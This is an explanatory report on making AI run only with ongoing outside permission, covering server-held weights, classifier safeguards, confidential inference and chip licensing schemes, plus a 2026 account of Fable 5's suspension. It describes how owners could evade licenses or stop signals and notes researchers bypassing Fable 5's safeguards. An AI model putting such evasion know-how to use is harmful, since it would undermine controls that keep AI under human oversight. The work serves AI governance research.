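# AI systems that cannot run without continuous outside authorization

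## What it means for an AI system to need outside permission

Some AI systems run only while a party other than their user keeps authorizing them. A chatbot on a company's website already works roughly like this, since the company can decline to answer the next request. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed building the same dependence into the chips that run AI models, so that a chip halts without a current license, and into the models themselves, so that a model is useless without its key. These proposals serve several goals. Companies want to protect expensive models from theft, the US government wants exported chips to stay with approved buyers, and some researchers want a way to halt AI work that becomes dangerous.

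### What there is to withhold, and who holds it

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

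The expensive training of an AI model produces a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model or change it. One way to change it is fine-tuning, or further training, which usually costs far less than the original training. A developer without the file can use distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs until it acquires similar skills.

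Inference is running a trained model to get outputs, as when a chatbot plans a trip for someone. In practice, the model's weights must be unencrypted on some machine during inference, because the arithmetic uses their actual values. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes them as too immature for inference at the necessary scale and speed.

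That machine nearly always contains AI accelerators, which are chips specialized for training and running models. The best known are graphics processing units, or GPUs. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for the US Congress by its advisory commission on China, explains that GPUs have an advantage over ordinary processors because they perform many calculations at the same time. Google's tensor processing units do a narrower range of work than GPUs but sometimes do it faster.

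Who holds the weights depends on how the developer releases the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of release options. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people can use it through an app, then through an interface that lets their own software send requests, and sometimes they can also fine-tune it through such an interface. In all these cases the weights stay on servers that the developer runs or rents, which this report calls server-held weights. The other end of the scale starts with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer cannot recall these weights after release, because hosting sites can take a file down but cannot remove the copies people have already stored.

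The chips that run an AI system often belong to neither its user nor its developer. The research group Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its capacity under long-term cloud contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Laboratories inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind, presumably use mostly their parent companies' chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A single chatbot answer can therefore involve a user who has neither the weights nor the chips, a developer who holds the weights, and a cloud company that owns the hardware. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer has both the weights and the hardware, and needs nobody else's permission to run it.

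### Stop commands and expiring permission

One way to give an outsider control over a machine is a stop command, a message that makes the machine shut down. This works well if the outsider controls the communication line to the machine, or if the machine's owner wants the command to work. Otherwise, the owner can block the message.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips with a built-in lock. It rejects the stop command because a chip may be in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and off the internet, where no "off" signal will reliably reach it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, a tamper-protected processor that would enforce updatable rules on an accelerator. It also rejects the stop command, because the device's owner ultimately controls what information reaches it and could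 block any stop signal. It argues that an expiring license is the only reliable remote off-switch.

An AI system that needs continuous outside permission stops when that permission expires without being renewed. Engineers call this kind of control a deadman's switch. By contrast, a system that only obeys stop commands keeps running when it receives no signal, so an owner who wants to keep it running has a reason to cut the communication line. If the system needs permission to continue, the same owner has to keep the line open.

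Authorizing a system through licenses that expire has two drawbacks. The first is that an authorizer who changes their mind cannot revoke a license already granted and has to wait for it to run out. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, stresses that the licensing it describes does not imply a power to shut chips down at will, and it does not advocate one. The second drawback falls on honest users, because a broken cable can stop their system just as a refusal would. Petrie proposes making each license last long enough, for instance days, for people to restore the connection or carry the messages some other way. Longer licenses make the system more tolerant of accidents but slower to stop, so every design has to balance the two.

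### One round of authorization

Here, a license is a cryptographically signed permission that lets a chip or model run for a set time or a set amount of computation. Petrie describes a version of this and how the license gets from the authorizer to the chip.

1. The device generates a nonce, a number that it will use only once, and sends it out as a request. The message will probably pass through the hands of the chip's owner.
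2. The authorizer decides whether to approve. If so, the authorizer signs a license that is valid for that nonce alone and sends it back.
3. The device checks that the signature is genuine and that the license matches the nonce. If both hold, the device adds a fixed amount to a stored usage allowance.
4. Each operation that the lock controls takes one off the allowance. At zero the device halts the circuits that the lock controls, until another valid license comes in.

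The signature in step 2 uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The authorizer signs with a private key, which it keeps secret. The device needs only the public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one, so an owner who reads everything stored in the device learns nothing that helps forge a license. The owner can still delay or discard the messages, but this doesn't help, because the device stops when its authorization runs out.

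A license must match the nonce in the device's current request, which prevents an owner from saving one good license and reusing it indefinitely. Petrie suggests a random 128-bit nonce, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Even if authorizers had already signed 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new nonce would match any earlier one would be about 10⁻²⁵.

The allowance is a running balance of operations. If a device has *A* operations left when the authorizer refuses to renew, and performs *r* of them per second, it stops after *A*/*r* seconds. If each license covers one day of work at full speed and the authorizer refuses further renewals just after granting one, the device lasts one day at full speed or two days at half speed. In Petrie's design, the owner cannot save the allowance for later by turning the chip off, because the balance resets to zero whenever the chip powers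 on. Other designs count time instead of operations, and CNAS allows for either. A timed license expires whether or not the chip does any work, but it needs a clock that the owner cannot set back.

A chip can receive its licenses without a permanent network connection, which is why these schemes are called offline licensing. The request and the license are short messages, and Petrie mentions satellite links and even the physical transport of storage devices as fallbacks.

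### How a distant party learns what a machine is running

The round above establishes that a license is genuine, but it gives the authorizer no information about the machine at the other end. Some authorizers will want to know which hardware and software will receive a secret or permission before they send it. The standard method is remote attestation, in which the device sends cryptographic evidence of its hardware and the software it is running.

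*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an informational document from the internet's technical standards body, divides remote attestation among three roles. The attester is the device that produces evidence. The verifier checks that evidence against known good values. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to do, for example whether to let the device onto a network.

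The evidence builds up in layers as the machine starts. In one example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system before handing control to it. Measuring a program here means computing a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The device signs the fingerprints with a protected key, and a verifier who knows the expected fingerprints can detect a substitution. Nothing measures the lowest layer, so the verifier relies on an outside party, typically the manufacturer, to vouch for it.

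Attestation is most useful together with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep data and code secret even from the machine's owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties of such an environment. Nothing outside it, including the core of the operating system, can access its memory. Debugging tools, which could be used to watch or alter the program, do not work inside it. It can also produce signed proof that it is running the expected code.

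A developer can use these properties to send a model to somebody else's computer without letting that party read the weights. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights stay encrypted in transit and in storage, and a separate key service holds the decryption key. The protected environment on the distant machine sends the key service its signed proof and a newly generated public key. If the proof shows that the environment is running the approved code, the service encrypts the decryption key so that only that environment can open it, then sends it over. The weights become readable only inside the protected environment. NVIDIA's technical page *Trust & Threat Model* describes a commercial version in which a customer's staff run the machines without seeing the unencrypted weights. The page lists physical attacks on the hardware among the threats this version does not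 protect against.

Releasing a key is a form of permission, but not necessarily a continuing one. The environment can keep using the key unless the design makes the permission lapse. By contrast, Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware watchdog that forces a computer to restart when regular, recent proof of its health stops coming. The watchdog works like a deadman's switch, though its purpose is to free machines from malicious software that blocks updates.

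Much of this machinery is already in use. CNAS uses the term hardware-enabled mechanism for a security or governance function built into AI hardware, and cites similar mechanisms in other products. iPhones use one to prevent the installation of unauthorized apps. Google uses another to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Many video games rely on a small security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. These mechanisms mostly check what software a device may run or is running, and a phone keeps working when it is out of range of any network. CNAS says some chip firms also offer "operating licenses" that allow particular chip features to be deactivated remotely, which is closer to continuous outside authorization.

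### Where the dependence can sit

Designers can build the need for permission into the server, the chip or the model. If the model stays on a provider's server, users receive its answers but never its weights, and the provider can refuse any request. A chip can be designed to stop or slow down without a current license, whichever model it is running. The model's weights can be protected so that they are of little use without a key, whatever the hardware. Licensed inference means running a model in any way that requires a valid license each time or each period, wherever the check takes place. Designers can also combine these methods, for example by having a server release a key to an encrypted model on a customer's chip.

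Chips attract particular attention because they are physical. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this makes it easier to place verifiable controls on chips than on data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. However, some controls do not by themselves stop a chip from working. Location verification, for example, estimates where a chip is from how quickly it answers a signal.

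These designs differ in what the refusing party withholds and who grants permission. The refusing party may withhold answers, a decryption key, the working of a processor, or only a particular use of it. Petrie and colleagues, for example, consider requiring licenses only for very large training runs. In a server arrangement, the developer normally grants permission. For chips, Petrie names domestic regulators or countries in an international agreement, and FlexHEG could accept a license from any one of several governments or require signatures from a majority or all of them. Whoever can sign can also refuse, and a thief who obtained the private keys could sign without limit.

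Systems also differ in how long they keep running after a refusal. A server can reject the very next request. A chip with a day's allowance can work at full speed for up to another day, and a FlexHEG device that must install an update every three months, one interval its designers suggest, could run for nearly that long.

Whether a copy of an AI system works without outside permission depends on what was copied. A chatbot's phone app does not work without the server, and encrypted weights do not work without the key. Unencrypted weights can run on any suitable chip that does not require a license. Bengio and colleagues expect the stolen weights of a closed model to pose risks similar to those of an open release, potentially without any of the mitigations.

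## The case for keeping the weights on the developer's servers

When the weights stay on the developer's servers, users already need continuing permission to use the model, without any special chip or license. They never receive a copy of the weights that they could unlock.

### Lending a model instead of publishing it

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this practice and gave a theory of it. AI researchers were then debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and data a laboratory should release, and Shevlane thought the debate left out an important option. A file of weights is information that people can inspect and copy, but it is also a tool that people can use on a suitable computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, much as a keycard lets someone into only certain rooms of a building.

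Shevlane argued that developers cannot control how people use a model by publishing only part of it, because users will know either too little to run it or enough to do whatever they like with it. Microsoft researchers, for example, published DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text, without the last piece of code needed to generate replies, but determined users could find substitutes online. A developer who shares information with only a few chosen people also cannot stop them from passing it on.

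OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was the main early example of keeping the weights on the developer's servers. Approved customers reached it through a web page or a programming interface. OpenAI generally allowed them to extract keywords from a text, banned spam, and decided case by case whether to allow uses involving social media posts. OpenAI could enforce these rules because it could see what customers were doing and block those who broke them. It could also change the rules later.

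Structured access combines limits on how people use a model with barriers to altering or reproducing it. The barriers protect the limits, since a user who can retrain a model can remove a restriction the developer built in. Shevlane also considered software that runs on the user's own computer and needs a key, possibly one that expires. He called this "an uphill struggle", because the developer has less control over the user's computer and cannot watch what happens there. Some products still have to run locally, such as self-driving cars, which cannot count on a good internet connection.

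### One request, from account to answer

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and its successors show how much an operator can now check. Each request comes from an account, which determines the models the customer can use, because Anthropic reserves some for organizations it has vetted. Operators can also limit the number of requests per customer, which Shevlane suggested as an obstacle to distillation. For its Opus 5 models, Anthropic is adding signals about an account's trustworthiness to the safeguards, so two customers who ask the same question may get different treatment.

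The request then goes through classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for particular kinds of misuse. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they run on every request and cover four areas: offensive hacking techniques, a large part of biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, attempts at distillation, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI. They examine everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

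In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request normally goes to a less capable model. By autumn 2026 this was Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for hacking. The user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. Software that uses the API gets a refusal with a field identifying the classifier that blocked the request. The request goes to another model only if the customer has set up a fallback.

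After a request passes the first check, the classifiers also examine what the model writes and can stop the response partway through. The customer still pays for the part already produced. Anthropic then keeps the exchange for 30 days, which lets it look for patterns of misuse that a check on one request would miss.

An operator can cut off a known customer more reliably than it can block particular uses of the model. To cut off a customer, it only has to stop running the model for that account, and no prompt can get around that. Blocking particular uses is harder because classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Even so, Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make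 any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

Cutting off a customer's access stops only future answers. The customer keeps the code, advice and lists of software flaws that the model has already supplied.

### Claude Mythos and Fable in 2026

Anthropic first used these controls to keep a model from the public in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because it feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely. Fortune (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among the companies that could use it for defensive security, along with roughly 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on June 2 that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws and that the company was extending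 the program to about 150 more organizations.

A week later Anthropic released two products based on one model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for the vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Fable 5 sent certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers makes this split possible. Much of the difference between the products lies in the checks around the model, so someone who obtained the weights behind Fable 5 would also have the model behind Mythos 5.

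The launch also showed that an operator can give users worse answers without telling them. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5 gave degraded answers about building cutting-edge AI. According to WinBuzzer (2026), Anthropic apologized for invisible safeguards that altered answers to suspected distillation requests, and switched to a visible fallback. Researchers had objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations. Visible fallbacks, however, may make the safeguards easier to probe. A second DeepLearning.AI article, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, reported that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting.

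On Friday, June 12, three days after the release, Anthropic withdrew both models entirely after receiving a US government order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under export control law, and that the models were off by late that evening. A government order could not have recalled an open-weight model in this way.

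The withdrawal was fast, but it cut off everybody. The government had asked Anthropic to exclude foreigners, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An operator can choose whom to refuse only by using what it knows about its customers.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. In its tests, several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws. If Anthropic was right, the withdrawal did little against that danger, since people could turn to another model.

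Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. The change took place on the servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. But updates can take longer to reach other companies' clouds. When Anthropic revised its biology classifier in August, it updated its own apps and platform first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's services to follow.

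The two-tier arrangement outlasted the dispute. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* described a new pair of products that again shared one underlying model. Vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for the less restricted version. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

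### Encrypted weights on a customer's machines

Some organizations cannot send their data to a developer's servers, often because of regulation. NVIDIA describes the usual choice as a compromise between protecting the model's weights and protecting the customer's data. A model offered through a programming interface keeps the weights secret but requires customers to send their data out. An open-weight model lets customers keep their data on their own systems but makes the weights public. Confidential inference runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, which is intended to protect both the weights and the data.

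In both NVIDIA's design and the one by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights arrive encrypted. A key service releases the decryption key into the protected environment only after remote attestation. The developer decides which software and hardware qualify.

The location of the key service partly determines how much the customer depends on continuing permission. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations. Running the service in the developer's account with the cloud company that hosts the model is the most convenient, but an attacker who took over that account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. Running it on a machine the developer owns avoids this danger but requires difficult engineering and a secure outside connection. The third option is to run it inside the protected environment, so the key never leaves that environment.

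For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. The developer could then refuse authorization by leaving the service disconnected, though a machine that already had the key might keep running.

NVIDIA's workflow relies even less on new decisions by the developer. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer loads the keys and the conditions for their release into a key system on the customer's premises. A machine that meets the conditions can get the key from that system. The developer's authorization is therefore closer to a standing instruction than to permission that someone renews.

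The developer also gives up most of the checks it can run on its own servers, because it no longer sees the prompts or responses. Any program that reads them unencrypted has to run inside the protected environment, so the developer would have to ship a misuse classifier with the model. Anthropic has announced a related service, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated safety monitoring on prompts and responses stored in a customer's own infrastructure. It was not yet available when Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2.

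NVIDIA notes that whoever operates the machine can still switch it off, block its network or decline to start the model. Either side can therefore prevent the model from starting, but the customer cannot start it without a key released on the developer's terms.

Some of the technology for running a developer's model on customers' machines is already commercial. Google announced in April 2025 that its Gemini models would run on customers' premises. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, described a connected version and an "air-gapped" one, which is cut off from outside networks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that the platform supported confidential computing on ordinary processors and GPUs. A year after the announcement, Buck, in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, still listed Gemini on NVIDIA's Blackwell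 chips as a preview. An air-gapped machine cannot receive authorization from Google over the internet, so any authorization it needs must already be on site or arrive another way.

The AI company Cohere says its Model Vault Encrypted product runs inference in a protected environment and uses an Intel service for remote attestation. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the product is meant to hide customers' prompts and responses from everyone else involved, including Cohere. This privacy goal does not require the model to stop when permission runs out.

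Other work is at an earlier stage. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, a template for other companies, and its *Reference Implementations* reports a version built with software from the security firm Fortanix and validated on one type of server. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a design, not a working deployment. Companies can already buy protection for data and models on machines they do not fully trust, but these products and designs mainly keep information secret. A model that needs its developer's continuing permission to run on a customer's machine would require more than that.

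### The operator's own copy

All these arrangements make the user depend on the operator. The operator has its own copy of the weights and can run it without anyone else's authorization.

In June, the US government stopped Fable 5 by ordering Anthropic to restrict it. Anthropic obeyed while objecting in public, and Anthropic itself had to shut out its foreign employees. If it had defied the order, it would have faced legal consequences, but its servers would have kept working.

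A developer can restrict its own staff to some extent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that the owner of a very dangerous model might choose to have no direct access to its weights. It could train the model on well-secured servers, encrypt the result and destroy the unencrypted copy, or train it inside a protected environment from the start. Either method would make it harder for an employee to steal the weights, though the company as a whole could still decide to run the model.

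Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in the hands of AI developers, who may have a commercial interest in their own decisions about access. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules that developers apply. He also argued that giving everyone the weights would not necessarily spread power. Each person would gain the freedom to use the model but no say over how others use it, and some tools mostly help people who are already powerful, such as AI surveillance, which an employee cannot use on a boss.

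The second reply weakens the case for open release, but it doesn't make an operator accountable. The first reply could do that if the outside body can enforce its rules and has a fair procedure for making them. In June the government had enough legal power to get its way within hours. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the procedure and wanted a transparent one set out in law.

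Shevlane also proposed a central repository that would host many developers' models, with a body of experts deciding who may use each one. This would move some decisions about access away from the developers. But a developer that kept its own copy could still run it without anyone else's permission. The repository could do the same with its copy, as could a thief who stole the weights from either.

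## The case for chips that stop without a current license

Everyone who runs an AI model needs chips, including the company that trained it and anyone who has stolen it. If the chips stop without a current license, whoever issues the licenses can deny one to the model's owner as well as its users.

### Why chips are easier to control than weights

Weights are easy to copy, but each additional chip must be manufactured. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a seller or a government can therefore withhold hardware. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 proposals for governing AI through hardware and gives two more reasons for this approach: large training runs use enough electricity for outsiders to detect them, and the number of operations used to train a model is a measurable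 proxy for its abilities.

Few companies make advanced AI chips. Nvidia dominates their design, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential machines. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometer generation in 2023. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) concludes that only a small number of allied countries would have to agree for every cutting-edge AI chip to have a lock. A rule requiring the lock could also be narrow, because high-end data-center AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

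Running one copy of a leading model takes far fewer chips than training it. Petrie and colleagues, who propose FlexHEG, accept that determined people will always find some chips outside any such scheme, and expect hardware controls to govern mainly the AI work that needs the most computation. Chip licenses therefore give more control over training a new model, or serving one to millions of people, than over running a stolen copy on a few machines.

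The early proposals grew out of US export controls. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted who may buy advanced AI chips, but these rules apply at the sale, and smugglers can divert a chip afterwards. A license that expires lets the seller control who can use a chip after the sale, because a smuggled chip stops being useful when nobody renews its license. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which recommends licensing through changes to chips' built-in software, says this would reduce the long-term value of stolen or smuggled hardware. It presents the measure as a supplement to export controls, not as perfect security.

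Chipmakers might also gain from a lock. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a government that trusts the lock may allow chip sales to countries it would otherwise cut off. They doubt that a lock would soon reopen sales to adversaries, because the government would need extremely high confidence in it. They think a lock is more likely to prevent new restrictions on countries that are neither adversaries nor close allies.

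### The designs of 2024

Two American research organizations published proposals ten days apart in January 2024. The CNAS proposal, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware, a device's built-in low-level software, was genuine and up to date. It could also require a current operating license for that particular chip, issued by the manufacturer or a regulator. Because of the firmware requirement, owners would have to install fixes for any flaws found in the module to keep their chips running.

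Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed introducing the licenses in stages because they did not expect one mechanism to work against everyone from the start. They distinguished users who would spend little on defeating it and fear discovery, users who would spend heavily but secretly, and users who would attack it openly. Chipmakers could soon add a simple license through a firmware update, as an extra precaution for exports to places where smuggling is likely. Chips that show visible signs of tampering would come next and would help where inspectors can visit. Chips that resist tampering without inspections would come later. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make their hardware adequately secure.

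CNAS also argued that governments could have the lock installed before deciding how to use it. Hardware takes years to change, but once it supports licenses, the policy on them can change quickly. To encourage chipmakers to do the work, CNAS suggested that the US Commerce Department promise them access to export markets in return for specific security features.

RAND, the other organization, published its paper on January 18. Its subtitle, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, includes the phrase "developing technical solutions to exempt items" that would otherwise fall under two export control categories. If the seller's government could limit a chip after export, it might not need to forbid the export. Gabriel Kulp and six coauthors described two mechanisms. One would restrict fast communication to a fixed group of chips and would not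 need recurring permission. The other was offline licensing.

RAND's licensing scheme has three parts, according to O'Gara and colleagues. A license sets how much work the chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a "throttling action" limits the chip when the license is used up. Ansari writes that RAND's chips would drop to 1 percent of their performance when a license expired. The nearest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock certain features of an Intel processor.

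Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, described a minimal version that a firmware update might add even to chips already sold. A license is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a license number, and the number of clock cycles (the basic ticks of a processor) the chip may run. Petrie chose to count cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. The design was meant only to switch chips on or off, so the firmware wouldn't need to detect what a chip was computing.

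The example license in Petrie's paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the license lasts a little under seven days.

When the chip starts or uses up a license, the firmware looks in memory for another one. It checks that the license belongs to this chip, that its number is higher than any the chip has already used, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the regulator's signature is genuine. If all four checks pass, the firmware records the license number and adds the allowance to the meter. Otherwise it displays an error and the chip does no computation.

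The rising license number prevents reuse without the need for a nonce, so a regulator can sign licenses in advance and deliver many at once. This suits an air-gapped data center, whose owner can send the regulator a list of chip identities, in the simplest case by email, and carry the licenses back in. But the owner could also save up licenses and keep running the chips long after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes remote attestation as a remedy. Before issuing more licenses, the regulator could require evidence that the chip had used the earlier ones.

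The chip also needs memory that its owner cannot rewrite, to record which licenses have been used. Some chips have tiny fuses that they can blow but never restore, though Petrie warns that only tens or hundreds may be free. If a chip had 100 and used one for each license, each license would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years of use. A chip without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a fresh random number at each start, as in the nonce scheme.

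Petrie would have a regulator decide on licenses and the chipmaker distribute them. A chipmaker that could refuse licenses would have a conflict of interest, since denying its own customers would bring bad publicity. The firmware could require signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of an approved group, to protect against a leaked signing key.

The main advantage of using firmware was that it could be deployed sooner. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version, and a year until deployment, compared with two to four years for a hardware lock. Based on Nvidia's public documentation, the H100 appeared to already have the necessary security features. In exchange, Petrie accepted weaker protection against physical attack. Owners of chips already sold would also have to install an update that only restricted them, so Petrie suggested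 requiring it by law or making warranties and future purchases depend on it. Two years later, Ansari still classified hardware-enforced licensing as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

### What a license should count

O'Gara and colleagues drew on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They consider measuring a license's allowance in several units besides clock cycles, and the choice of unit affects which uses the license limits.

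Clock cycles and energy use measure how hard a chip is working, whatever the task. A count of arithmetic operations tracks AI work more closely, because neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Traffic between chips indicates work spread over many of them, as in large training runs. The chip could also limit only one of these when a license expires. For example, a regulator worried about giant training runs might restrict chip-to-chip traffic but let owners keep using each chip alone.

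Several meters are harder to fool than one, because a false reading may disagree with the others. They also let the regulator change what it limits if AI developers come to depend on a different resource. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large each allowance should be and how to verify licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Thousands of locks in one chip

The CNAS module and the firmware license each put the lock in one place, so an owner who defeats it there can run the chip without authorization. Petrie responded in 2025 with the embedded off-switch, a design that spreads thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each chip. Each block works independently and needs its own permission.

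Each block contains a random number generator that makes nonces, a circuit that checks signatures, and a counter that holds the usage allowance. The authorizer's public key is part of the wiring, so nobody can replace it after manufacture. The block also contains some "essential logic", a simple piece of the chip's ordinary work. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Other blocks could do addition.

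The essential logic makes the lock harder to bypass. If the blocks only sent an "allowed" signal to the rest of the chip, an owner could try to imitate it. In Petrie's design, when a block stops, data goes to the wrong place or a sum is missing, so the chip's results become faulty.

Every block on the chip keeps its own allowance, which falls with each operation and resets to zero when the power goes off. A stolen chip that has lost power therefore will not work until an authorizer approves it again.

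The blocks are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

Communication and design work may cost more than the silicon. Each block makes its own nonce, so a chip with 1,000 blocks needs 1,000 licenses at every renewal. Petrie considers a million such chips renewing twice a day for five years, which would require 3.65 trillion licenses, or about 23,000 signatures per second. (The paper gives 36 trillion, but its own figures multiply to 3.65 trillion.) No official could review each request, so software would have to issue the licenses under a policy that people set. The nonces also have to leave the chip, and Petrie acknowledges that even about 10 kilobytes of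 outgoing data may worry operators of air-gapped data centers, who fear leaks.

Chipmakers would have to fit the blocks into already difficult layouts. A flaw in a block could stop a chip whose owner was entitled to use it, though Petrie thinks ordinary methods for testing chip components can keep this risk low.

Petrie argues for so many blocks because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the work they do, and then repeat this on every chip. This reverses the usual problem in computer security, where a defender has to stop every attack and an attacker needs to succeed only once. The design is meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret project with a budget of around a billion dollars and, more ambitiously, by a government, so it can tolerate the loss of a few chips.

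The blocks in a chip can also differ, so that finding one weakness doesn't defeat them all. Some could count licenses instead of generating random numbers. Others could use secret keys shared with the authorizer, in case quantum computers break public-key signatures.

Petrie also describes a block that uses no cryptography. Its maker stores 10,000 secret bits in it and gives the authorizer a copy, and each license has to supply 50 of the bits, chosen at random. A hundred licenses over five years would reveal at most half of the secret. An attacker who had recorded them all would still have to guess about 25 bits, with 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible combinations. If the block accepts one attempt per second, trying them all takes about a year. These blocks would use monthly licenses to reveal their secrets more slowly. In a chip that also has blocks with daily licenses, the daily blocks normally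 stop the chip first, and the monthly blocks are a backup in case somebody has defeated the daily ones.

### A daily license against a monthly one

The license period determines how much an owner can still do after a refusal. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly the H100's rated speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose also that real training achieves 40 percent of that speed. Together the chips perform

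10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

A day has 86,400 seconds. If the authorizer refuses further licenses just after renewing one, the results are as follows.

| License length | Operations still possible after refusal | Longest network outage the chips survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²³ | 1 day |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 30 days |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. With a monthly license, the owner of these chips could complete a training run of that size after the refusal. A daily license would leave time for about 3.5 percent of the run, or about a third with 100,000 chips.

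The outage figures are the best case, since an outage may begin just before a license runs out. Chips can avoid a sudden stop by renewing early, but this lets them do more work after a later renewal is refused. If they always renew a one-day license with half a day left, they can keep running through any outage of up to half a day, but right after each renewal they are licensed for a day and a half of work.

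In Petrie's embedded design, the allowance resets when the power fails, however long the license had left to run. A storm that cut both electricity and communications would therefore stop the chips until somebody could deliver new licenses. Designs that keep their licenses in permanent memory can restart without outside contact.

The best length for a license depends on its purpose. A month may be short enough to make smuggled chips a bad investment. An authorizer who wants to interrupt a dangerous training run would need a much shorter period.

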